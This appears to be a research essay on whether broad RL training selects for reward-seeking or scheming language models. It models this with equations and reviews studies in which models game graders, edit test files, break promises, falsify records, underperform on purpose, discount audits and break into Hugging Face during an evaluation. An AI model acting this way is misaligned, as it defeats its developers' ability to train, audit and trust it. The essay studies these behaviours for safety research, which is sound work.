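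Carlsmith describes two ways a long-term goal could arise. A model might acquire the goal for unrelated reasons and later realise that high scores help protect it. Or training might push the model towards a long-term goal because having one motivates it to score well. In 2023, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its own training, and was trained by standard methods on diverse, long tasks. A language model could also acquire long-term goals from its pretraining text. A model that wants to be deployed regardless of reward, one of the types Redwood Research calls fitness-seekers, already has a goal that extends past the episode.

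### Changes that move the boundary

Longer training episodes allow later outcomes to affect reward. If an attempt lasts for days, keeping access to a computer or avoiding interruption can raise that attempt's score, so a model can benefit without caring about later episodes. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk of scheming, but this protection is incomplete. If a grader accurately judges whether an action will increase a company's long-term profit, the best policy in a short episode may be to aim for long-term profit.

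Sharing reward between transcripts extends the boundary to other copies of the model. Suppose two agents work on one software project, and one can raise the other's chance of success by 0.5 by lowering its own by 0.2. If the trainer scores them separately, the helper loses 0.2 and training discourages helping. If each receives the sum of the two scores, the helper gains 0.3. Training then rewards concern for outcomes in other transcripts, but only those that share the score.

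Persistent memory, such as notes that a model keeps between attempts, lets its actions affect later attempts. That alone doesn't make training reward long-term investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, each move affected the next step's reward, but the simple policy-gradient learner still defected. Training rewards the investment when actions also get credit for rewards in later attempts, as they do when language models train on the combined reward of several attempts. But if a model already has a long-term goal, notes let it pursue that goal over many attempts even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

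Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that an agent that invested would not be there to collect the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in some settings with small populations. The method did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where an outer loop had made the system change its users' interests faster.

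## Why diverse training might select for general reward-seeking

In the two-room maze, a network that pursued the coin and one that pursued the reward signal earned the same score, so training did not favor either. Training across thousands of environments could favor reward-seeking. Coins, passing tests and tidy spreadsheets each bring reward in only some environments, while aiming for whatever the grader checks can bring reward in all of them.

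The worry predates agentic training. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, considered in 2022 what would happen if developers used human feedback to train one network on many hard tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing and games. The phrase "playing the training game", for a model that understands its training and aims to score well in it, comes from Cotra's essay. The argument that broad training produces such models has three premises and a conclusion:

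1. Training strengthens whatever thinking comes before reward.
2. In many environments, thinking about the grader leads to a higher score.
3. Skills specific to one environment help little in the others.
4. So the wider the mix of environments, the more training strengthens thinking about graders compared with any local skill.

Small transformers switched from memorising tasks to learning them once they were trained on enough tasks. If the argument is right, what a model aims at should change in a similar way.

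### What reward strengthens

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first premise with a language model that could act as two characters. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight model on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Half the example answers came from "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and half from "Bob", who does the reverse. Each answer began with the character's name, and the fine-tuned model used each name about half the time.

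They then ran RL on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. RL on B questions selected Bob instead. Training strengthened the whole character that had produced the rewarded answers, including its name, even though the reward never depended on the name.

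The mathematics behind this treats the model as a mixture of fixed patterns of behaviour. Pattern $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the model's attempts, proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$, and earns $r_i$ on average. With $\bar{R}$ for the average reward of the whole mixture, the policy gradient changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, if training runs long enough, every pattern that earns less reward than the best one disappears. If several patterns tie for the best, the one that starts out most common keeps growing relative to the others.

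Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) applies the same equation to motives. Reward usually depends only on what a model did, so wanting to help the user and wanting a high score can earn the same reward. The motive that was more common before RL then tends to become dominant, even if the two lead to very different behaviour after release.

A large enough head start can also delay the spread of a pattern that earns more. Suppose 30% of attempts solve a task honestly and earn 0.8 on average, 1% use a cheat that always earns 1, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.25. The honest pattern's update is 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the cheat's is 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, so honest work spreads faster at first. The cheat still takes over eventually, because once honest work is common, only the cheat earns more than the average. In Geodesic's simulations, which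 update on small random samples of attempts, runs with the same starting point could end up with different habits.

These results support the first premise but make the conclusion harder to establish, because a rare habit of thinking about graders has to get more reward than competing habits for long enough to overcome their head start. Geodesic's model contains only one task, so it does not show whether adding tasks would help.

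### Three kinds of motive with the same score

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research developed with a co-author, asks which motives would cause training to keep them. It calls any computation that influences a network's actions a cognitive pattern. A pattern might be as narrow as closing every open bracket or as broad as a plan for scoring well. To predict which patterns survive, Mallen draws a chain of causes. For a coding agent, a simple version is:

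actions → tests passed and marks from a reward model → reward → influence after release → long-term power

A motive survives if acting on it leads to reward, and so to influence over what the released model does. Three families can do this equally well:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence after release or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- Schemers aim at something that influence would help them get, such as long-term power.
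- Mixtures of narrower drives aim at things that come before reward, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in writing tasks.

The motive developers usually want is at a disadvantage whenever the grader makes mistakes. If 3% of tests are wrong, an agent that wants only correct code can pass at most 97% of them, while a competent member of any of the three families can pass them all. Redwood Research points out that developers can narrow this disadvantage with inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that cheating no longer conflicts with following instructions.

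Fitness only partly predicts what training produces, because training does not optimise behaviour perfectly. Many models finish RL without trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward. Mallen compares the process to Bayesian inference, with pretraining and the network's structure supplying much of the prior.

Broad training might favor a general motive to seek reward over a mixture of narrow drives. Suppose a model meets a new kind of task for which it has no tailored drive, but it knows what the grader would reward. Only a general motive would lead the model to use that knowledge, so the training update strengthens that motive. Language models similarly learn general patterns from text because those patterns help to predict many documents.

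However, a model doesn't need a separate drive for every task. If a developer grades with only hidden tests and one reward model, a model might earn nearly all the reward with two drives, no matter how many coding projects and writing topics the training includes. The number of kinds of grader may therefore matter more than the number of environments.

### Why reward is not the only simple target

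In *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Mallen argues that other goals are about as simple as reward and need as little extra reasoning.

A reward-seeking model could aim for a high return on a single action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that come after it, rather than a high score for the whole episode. Most agentic training gives one score at the end and credits every action equally, so this model would behave exactly like one that aims for a high episode score. Their behavior can differ when developers reward individual steps. Mallen considers the action-level aim less likely if an action is only one token, since the model would have little room to reason about each action.

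Training might instead produce a model whose goal is to have influence after release. Such a model would normally score well in training, but would give up reward if earning it might lead developers to retrain or withdraw the model. To tell it apart from a reward-seeker, developers could give a model control of its own training inside an isolated container and truthfully offer high reward for misbehaving. A reward-seeker would take the offer and an influence-seeker would hide its motive, but the test works only if the model trusts the developers.

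Attempts to remove reward-seeking can therefore leave something harder to detect. If developers discard every model that takes the offer, the remaining models include influence-seekers, schemers, reward-seekers that did not believe the offer, and models with good motives. Redwood Research's later essay on the risks calls this process a ratchet.

A model could also aim to do better than other attempts at the same task, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others. If two of eight attempts pass, either could raise its own advantage from about 1.73 to about 2.65 by making the other fail. Separate containers normally prevent this, but the grading rule would reward it.

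Evidence that a model cares about being graded well therefore doesn't show exactly what it wants. Mallen also expects real models to have a mix of motives, in which a small concern for long-term power could matter once the model believes it is no longer in training.

### A model of the threshold

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument from breadth into equations. It sorts a model's transcripts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it does not. If a share $p$ belongs to the reasoning kind, the expected reward in one environment is

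$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Here $a$, the reward-seeking skill, is the model's average reward when it thinks about reward, and $b$, the local skill, is its average reward when it does not. With $p = 0.01$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1/3$, the expected reward is about 0.34.

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an underlying number through an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. Call these numbers $z$ for $p$, $x$ for $a$ and $y$ for $b$. Following the gradient of $J$ gives

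$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(a-b), \quad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,p\,a(1-a), \quad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

The $\alpha$ terms are learning rates, which the essay calls learnabilities. Thinking about reward becomes more common when it gets more reward than the alternative, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the model practises it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it starts with a higher score and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if its own skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

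Now add environments. If a fraction $c$ of each improvement carries over to every other environment, and the $n$ environments are alike, learning speeds up by a factor of

$$1 + (n-1)c$$

Training in more environments can speed up some kinds of learning more than others. If the habit of thinking about reward transfers completely between environments and local skills don't transfer at all, training in 50 environments instead of one strengthens the habit 50 times as fast, while each local skill improves at the same rate as before.

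A simplification shows how many environments it takes. Suppose that the habit transfers completely, local skill does not transfer, and the reward-seeking skill $a$ stays fixed. While $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1. A sigmoid changes at the rate $p(1-p)$ times the change in $z$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx n\,\alpha_z\,(a-b)\,p^2 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx -\,n\,\alpha_z\,(a-b)$$

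So $1/p$ falls at a rate proportional to the number of environments times the skill gap. The gap closes as the local skill catches up, so it adds up to a finite amount, $G = \int \alpha_z (a-b)\,dt$. Reward-seeking takes over if $1/p$ gets close to zero before that happens, which requires roughly

$$n > \frac{1}{p_0\,G}$$

where $p_0$ is the share of reward-seeking transcripts before RL. If $a$ stays at 0.8, $b$ starts at 1/3 and the learning rates are equal to 1, $G$ comes to 1.95, or about 2. A model that starts with $p_0 = 0.01$ then needs about 50 environments, and one that starts with 0.001 needs about 500.

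This rule is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* also reports a roughly straight boundary, including in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills, learning rates and similarity to one another. The essay rescaled the distances between environments to make the results comparable, so only the slopes are informative, and the simulated numbers of environments can't be used as predictions.

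The size of the effect also depends on the update rule. In the equations above, a rare habit strengthens slowly because the model seldom samples it. If each update instead changed the habit's log-odds by the skill gap, regardless of how rare the habit was, the threshold would grow with the logarithm of $1/p_0$. For the same two starting points, it would be only 3 and 4 environments. This is an extreme case, since real training cannot reinforce a habit the model never samples, but the threshold could still be well below 50 and 500.

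### How well the premises hold

The second premise requires a skill gap. Thinking about the grader doesn't help when the request already implies what earns reward, as in the earlier example of maths problems and essays. If thinking about the grader helps in only one in five environments, the thresholds rise to about 250 and 2,500.

Reasoning about graders also takes effort, which matters most where the trainer penalises long transcripts. If this effort lowered the reward-seeking skill from 0.8 to 0.75, the accumulated gap would fall from 1.95 to 1.52 and the threshold would rise by almost 30%. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested that training would not select for this extra reasoning if reward-seeking still depended on local skill in every environment. But the commenter added that one general motive could be easier to learn than hundreds of separate skills.

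The third premise looks the weakest. As the commenter pointed out, arithmetic works in many environments without any thought about reward. So do reading error messages and checking one's work. Xiaomi's earlier model improved at mathematics after RL on coding-agent tasks. If such skills transfer, broad training strengthens them too, and the skill gap closes sooner.

The simplified calculation is very sensitive to this. The table shows roughly how many environments reward-seeking needs when $G$ would be 2 without any transfer of local skill.

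| Share of local skill that transfers | Reward-seeking starts at 1% | Reward-seeking starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 53 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99 | never |
| 2% | never | never |

"Never" appears because local skill and the habit of thinking about reward both develop faster as $n$ grows, and beyond a certain point more environments hardly change the balance between them. When the environments are alike and all three quantities transfer equally well, adding environments speeds up training but doesn't change its result. The argument from breadth therefore works only if reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with.

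The simplification disadvantages reward-seeking in two ways. It keeps the reward-seeking skill fixed, but in the full equations that skill improves with practice and can also transfer. It also treats the two skills as separate, although a model that thinks about its grader can still use everything it knows about programming. *Physics of RL* notes that a more realistic version would let local skill improve the reward-seeking skill but not the reverse. The gap might then never close, and reward-seeking would win more easily.

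Specific drives may also be easier to learn than a general one. A model that aims at passing tests doesn't have to work out what the grader rewards. But according to Redwood Research, a general reward-seeker has an advantage when the grader changes. It only has to learn what the new grader rewards, and can then use its existing abilities to produce it.

Broad training also does not always favour the most general pattern available. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that learned to refuse three of six labelled kinds of task through RL on the other three. They had deliberately supplied characters that behaved this way, so we can infer little from the result about how often this happens naturally. But it shows that training on several kinds of task can select a pattern that fits exactly those kinds.

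*Physics of RL* proposes measuring the missing quantities by giving a language model a set of environments in which reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tuning the model to reason this way often enough for RL to reinforce the habit. Training on one environment at a time would show how far the habit and each skill carry over to the others. Training on larger sets would show whether a rarer habit needs more environments to become dominant. According to the essay, existing commercial training runs are too complicated for testing the assumptions one by one.

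### When the score is a means to something else

A schemer could also have produced the transcripts that *Physics of RL* counts as reward-seeking, so diverse training could strengthen scheming too. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that one model reasoned about reward more often as its RL continued, but expresses doubt that anyone could tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

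Carlsmith's main reason for taking schemers seriously is a counting argument. A model that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as reward on the episode or the outcome its developers rewarded. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them over the long term and believes that scoring well now will help it get them. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to scoring well without it.

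Carlsmith does not conclude that scheming is more likely in proportion to the number of goals that could lead to it. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can't predict where he will eat from the fact that his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training may likewise favor one class of model over another. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer that scores well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out.

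Because there are so many such goals, training could also be more likely to turn a model into a schemer. If the model's goal still earns less than the maximum reward when it comes to understand its training, some long-term goal may be closer to its current goal than the exact goal that earns full reward is. But earlier training will already have pushed the model towards the rewarded outcomes, so a goal that doesn't lead to scheming may be closer still.

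Another argument is that schemers can have simpler goals, because many different goals can lead to scheming. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, each concept takes up about a millionth of the model. Any capable model will also need to understand concepts such as reward and honesty, so using one of them as a goal should add little complexity.

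There are several arguments against expecting training to produce schemers. One is that a schemer's plan may fail because training keeps changing its goal even while it scores well. Carlsmith imagines a man who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. The man may end up caring about bricks instead. A schemer's goal could also drift, because any long-term goal that motivates a high score leads to the same behaviour in training, so reward doesn't favour keeping the original one.

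The goal must then survive until a model can achieve it. A model too weak to escape human control may have to influence the goals of its successor, which would influence the next model in turn, and each step could fail. A very ambitious model might accept that risk, particularly if it gives up little by scoring well in training.

Schemers also need extra reasoning to connect a distant goal to the current task and look for chances to act on it. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning outweighs any advantage schemers get from having simpler goals, though both effects may be too small to matter. *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer might lose its original goal. Training never uses the part of the model that limits reward-seeking to cases where it serves that goal, so this part could fade and leave a model that simply seeks reward or influence.

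Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber the other goals that score well, a preference against schemers in training could overcome the difference. If the ratio were $2^{100}$ to one, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would be enough, and a training run may include millions of updates. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about training that puts strong pressure on models to perform, and more worried about training in which a model can acquire a long-term goal early and keep it. Limits on time or transcript length would add to the pressure to perform, but they would also penalise explicit reasoning about graders, which may favour a mixture of narrower drives over both reward-seekers and schemers.

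## Evidence on reward pursuit in trained language models

A learned learner changes its behaviour when the evidence about reward changes. A language model that pursues reward should likewise change its behaviour when it learns that its grader rewards something different. A model that runs on fixed habits should not change, and a model that aims to please the user should ignore the grader's preferences. In the two-room maze, an experimenter could tell these kinds of network apart by making the reward input contradict the coin. Researchers have run similar tests on language models by making the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or the developer.

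### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test of reward pursuit would describe the grader's preferences in the prompt and check whether the model followed them, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a model chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice, so its answer alone would make it look loyal to users.

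The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers that treated a false claim as true, for example that OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks for single quotation marks. They then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The documents covered only what each party preferred and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

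A change in behaviour after this training is still ambiguous. A model that starts using single quotation marks may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The solution was to teach two opposite preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that a rival authority $D$, such as users, prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that contain $f$, the measure is

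$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that favours users. The researchers also express the gap in log-odds, replacing each share $R$ with $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, so that they can average it across features that start out common and features that start out rare.

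The experiments used three coding choices with no right answer: which type of quotation mark to use, whether to build lists in a loop or in a single expression, and whether to handle errors or stop at them. The alternatives to the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU regulation.

To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. On the list feature, the copy trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and this copy had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the other two.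 The measure is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of a model than for deciding whom a single model serves.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the measure to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, all taken from a capabilities-focused RL run before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour was larger in the latest snapshot than in the earliest, whichever rival authority they used. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. If the later snapshots had only become better at acting on whatever the documents contained, those gaps should have grown too. The gap in the grader's favour grew clearly on the short Python tasks and on one task about keeping promises, but the increase was smaller and less consistent on two other sets of tasks.

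The promise task also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and it can finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. Before the test, the researchers trained one copy of each snapshot on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy on documents with those two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

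| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the new training, so teaching it that the grader rewards completion left its behaviour roughly unchanged, even though the same documents said that the leadership demanded honesty. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. The early snapshot became more honest under both sets of documents, probably because both made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where a model can avoid a penalty by falsifying records, the difference between the two sets of documents was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

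These results go well beyond adapting within a task, because the late snapshot's beliefs about its grader changed whether it kept its word. However, the researchers instilled those beliefs by changing the model's weights, not through its context. In the terms of the sales-data example, they edited the model's prior over graders and saw its choice of submission change. They did not test whether the model could infer the grader's preferences from evidence it met during a task.

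Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning. They considered other explanations for the trend, such as later snapshots reasoning longer and so recalling the documents more often, and judged that none accounted for it. The evidence on o3 still comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

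### Training on a grader that a model can cheat

Redwood Research supplied a separate check with two models it had trained by RL on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. On the list feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the original model. For the version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

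The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning only to edit test files would give a model no reason to follow a grader's preferences about how to build lists, so the increase suggests a broader tendency to serve the grader. The difference between the two models also shows how much the starting point can matter. Redwood had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more explicitly.

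### A hint about reward in the prompt

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test closer to an inner loop, because the weights stay fixed and the evidence about reward is in the prompt. For example, a user asks for an odd number, but a data field next to the request indicates a reward for an even one. The late o3 snapshot followed this hint more often than the early snapshot or the released o3 did, across many wordings of the instructions.

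The model's response depended on what the field meant. Later snapshots increasingly followed the field when the researchers renamed it "score" or "grade" too, but not when they renamed it "cost" or "loss". This pattern is consistent with a habit tied to the idea of a good mark, but not with a habit of copying any number in a data field.

The model was less sensitive to the risk of being caught. In one variant, the prompt specified that a certain percentage of responses would be checked against the user's instructions. Suppose the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the hint describes the real scoring and a 10% chance that the grader checks the instruction. If an audited answer that breaks the instruction gets no reward, the expected reward is $0.9(1-q)$ for following the hint at audit rate $q$ and 0.1 for following the instruction. Following the hint has the higher expected reward only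 if $q$ is below about 89%. At an audit rate of 99%, the model would have to be more than 99% sure that the hint is right for following it to be the better choice.

The late snapshot reacted somewhat to the audit rate, but it sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain or when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning. Some transcripts include the conclusion that the warning was a bluff, perhaps because there would be too much data for anyone to review. A model that assigns a low probability to being audited can follow the hint and still be maximising its expected score. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a fixed habit of following the hint from a calculation that adapts to incentives but underestimates the chance of an audit.

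In the comments, one reader argued that such an open hack suggests a model that cares only about its current score, since a schemer would avoid exposing itself. The post's author replied that nothing in training up to that point had penalised open misbehaviour, so a schemer would have had little reason to hide it. The author also doubted that developers would heavily retrain a model over a trick in a toy test.

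### Reasoning about graders and overseers

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied metagaming for OpenAI in March 2026, using the same RL run of o3. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a task presents. For example, a model asked to fix a program is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will detect its shortcut. The reasoning need not be correct or lead to misbehaviour.

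Metagaming became more common during the run, in tests of both alignment and ability. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model writes that it is probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training had included no alignment environments. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred on some tasks where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Later snapshots also searched their files for a grader more often. Training should favour this habit when similar requests have different graders and the environment shows which one applies.

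More reasoning about reward did not always change what the model did. In one test, a model fills in a private survey about how much power it wants and then has to give a copy to a safety board. During training, o3 considered a wider range of ideas about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. The number of transcripts that mention graders is therefore weak evidence that graders influence what the model does.

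The influence can also be stronger than the writing suggests. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. They also review Anthropic's work on the internal activations of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers weakened the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This does not show whether the model valued the grader's approval.

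Alignment training had uneven effects. The table compares the late o3 snapshot with the released model on three tests. In the first, the model is asked to fix a software fault that cannot be fixed. In the second, it learns that a high test score will lead to an unwelcome consequence, such as losing abilities. In the third, it can avoid a penalty by falsifying records.

| Test | Metagaming, late snapshot | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late snapshot | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
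|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| High score has a bad consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the third row may mean only that the model learned to act well without adopting the reasons for it, or learned to stop writing its reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these possibilities apart. The misaligned action in the second row is to answer badly on purpose, which a model that cared only about its test score would never do. The released o3 seemed to be motivated at least partly by what would happen to it afterwards.

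### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

The writer nostalgebraist argued in the summer of 2026 that these findings are hard to reconcile with everyday experience. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that the evaluator could not give it a meaningful score. If the model treated every request as a contest with a grader, it would be almost useless at work. Yet nostalgebraist used it nearly every day to write code and discuss software design, and could not recall seeing it cheat.

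To explain this, nostalgebraist distinguishes two possible results of RL. A reward-instilled reflex is a habit that stays the same whatever the context shows, while flexible reward-pursuit changes its methods as the evidence changes. Many of Claude Fable 5's writing mannerisms look like reflexes. A user can tell the model that a phrase is irritating, and the model will agree, explain accurately why the phrase fails with this reader, and then use it again. A model trying to satisfy the reader, or even a judge who cared about the reader, would stop. In meta-RL terms, a reflex is a habit that the outer loop trained into the weights and the inner loop does not revise.

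nostalgebraist accepts that models also pursue reward flexibly, but expects to find this mainly where a task looks graded, as a benchmark or a hacking exercise does. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included a clear case of the flexible kind. As Højmark and colleagues recount, the model put exploits into intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. That is exploration of the grader, an action taken for what it reveals, and a fixed response could hardly produce it in an unfamiliar task.

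A small experiment by nostalgebraist points the same way. When Claude models had to improve a piece of work in a loop that returned a score, they found solutions that scored well but missed what the score was meant to measure. When the prompt gave the same marking criteria as a description of the goal and no score was returned, the solutions were much closer to the intent. nostalgebraist calls this evidence anecdotal. If it holds up, it resembles the middle stage in the digit experiments, where a transformer used its context to recognise a familiar kind of task. The model would first recognise that it is being graded and then behave as training had taught it to on such tasks.

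Schoen disagreed in the comments, citing the contrastive study as evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He also thought nostalgebraist gave personal experience too much weight, since other users report that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding. Schoen offered a simpler explanation for the models' good software design, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that skills learned in RL generalise further than bad habits do. He thought AI companies probably train for good design directly, by having language models grade work against written criteria.

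nostalgebraist answered that the adaptation to graders was not in dispute. The claim was about where it appears. Schoen considered this a much weaker position than the essay had suggested, amounting to the view that reward-seeking is less flexible in some contexts and perhaps rarer after release. On that narrower question the evidence so far is compatible with both of them. In OpenAI's sample of traffic from its own staff's use of a coding agent, about 0.01% of conversations contained confirmed metagaming, and in a sample of ChatGPT traffic about 0.03% of the model's turns did. These rates cover only reasoning that the models wrote out, and they say nothing about reflexes.

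They also disagreed about the concept of metagaming. A board game player has read the rules and knows what lies outside the game, but a language model has only the text it is given. Two people could send the same request, and one might expect the model to think about how they will mark the work while the other regards this as out of bounds. Schoen agreed that the concept needs a better definition but thought some cases were clear enough, such as when a task mentions no monitor and the model refrains from cheating because one might be watching.

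Another commenter noticed a confound. Tasks that look graded are also usually long tasks that an agent does alone, while everyday use consists of short exchanges in which a person corrects mistakes. Cheating might depend mostly on the length of the run and the lack of supervision, and little on whether the task looks graded. An experiment could settle this by giving a model the same work in long and short runs, each with and without a visible score. nostalgebraist presents the main idea as a testable prediction and does not claim to have tested it.

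### The Hugging Face break-in and a later test

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR investigated how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation and concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. We would expect an agent to seek this information if it were uncertain about its grader and had a long trial ahead of it, but the finding does not settle what the agents wanted the information for.

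OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The behaviour changed, but the motive may not have, since a reward-seeker that expects graders to punish overreach would also stay within bounds. To find out, a developer has to look at the model's behaviour in other situations as well.

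### More training or more varied training

None of these studies isolates the effect of varied training, which the argument for general reward-seeking depends on. The late o3 snapshot had received more RL than the early one, was probably more capable, and had probably been trained on more distinct tasks. Any of these differences could explain its stronger response to the grader. The other models also differ from one another in pretraining, graders and safety training.

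The two models that Redwood trained to cheat practised on coding tasks with one type of grader, and their preference for the grader's side still grew. This suggests that the preference can grow without great variety in training. A flaw that a model can exploit may be enough to make it attend to graders, at least if it was already inclined to. Variety could still strengthen the tendency or extend it to tasks unlike those in training.

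To separate the effect of varied training environments from the effect of more training problems, the number of problems must be held fixed. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports such an experiment, although it measured only coding ability. One model trained on 20,000 problems from a single environment, and another on 5,000 problems from each of four. Even on problems like those in the single environment, the model trained on four environments solved more within ten attempts, though slightly fewer on the first attempt. Nobody has reported measuring reward-seeking in a pair of models like this.

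Such a study would need several versions of the training, all starting from the same model. Some would vary the environments and keep one grader, and others would vary the graders within one environment, to test whether reward-seeking depends on the number of kinds of grader. The toy model of reward-seeking predicts a threshold in the number of environments, so the study would need to test more than two numbers of environments. Spreading a fixed number of problems over more environments also leaves less practice in each, so training has to continue until scores level off. Otherwise a difference in reward-seeking could reflect unfinished learning of local skills.

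The measurements would take more work than the training design suggests. For a single rival authority, the contrastive method needs six fine-tuned copies of every trained model, because it tests three features in two directions each. Simulations of competing habits have also reached different outcomes from the same starting point, so each version of the training would need several runs. Four versions with three runs each would require 72 copies, not counting the starting model.

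Even then, the study would measure how a model acts on beliefs trained into its weights. Testing the inner loop would take a further experiment, in which the grader's preferences change without notice and the model can discover them only from the scores of its earlier attempts. The trials in which OpenAI models learned to falsify a checklist came close, but the prompts included an instruction to improve a low score. A cleaner version would give the model an ordinary request, let it see the scores, and leave it to choose between raising the score and doing what the user asked.
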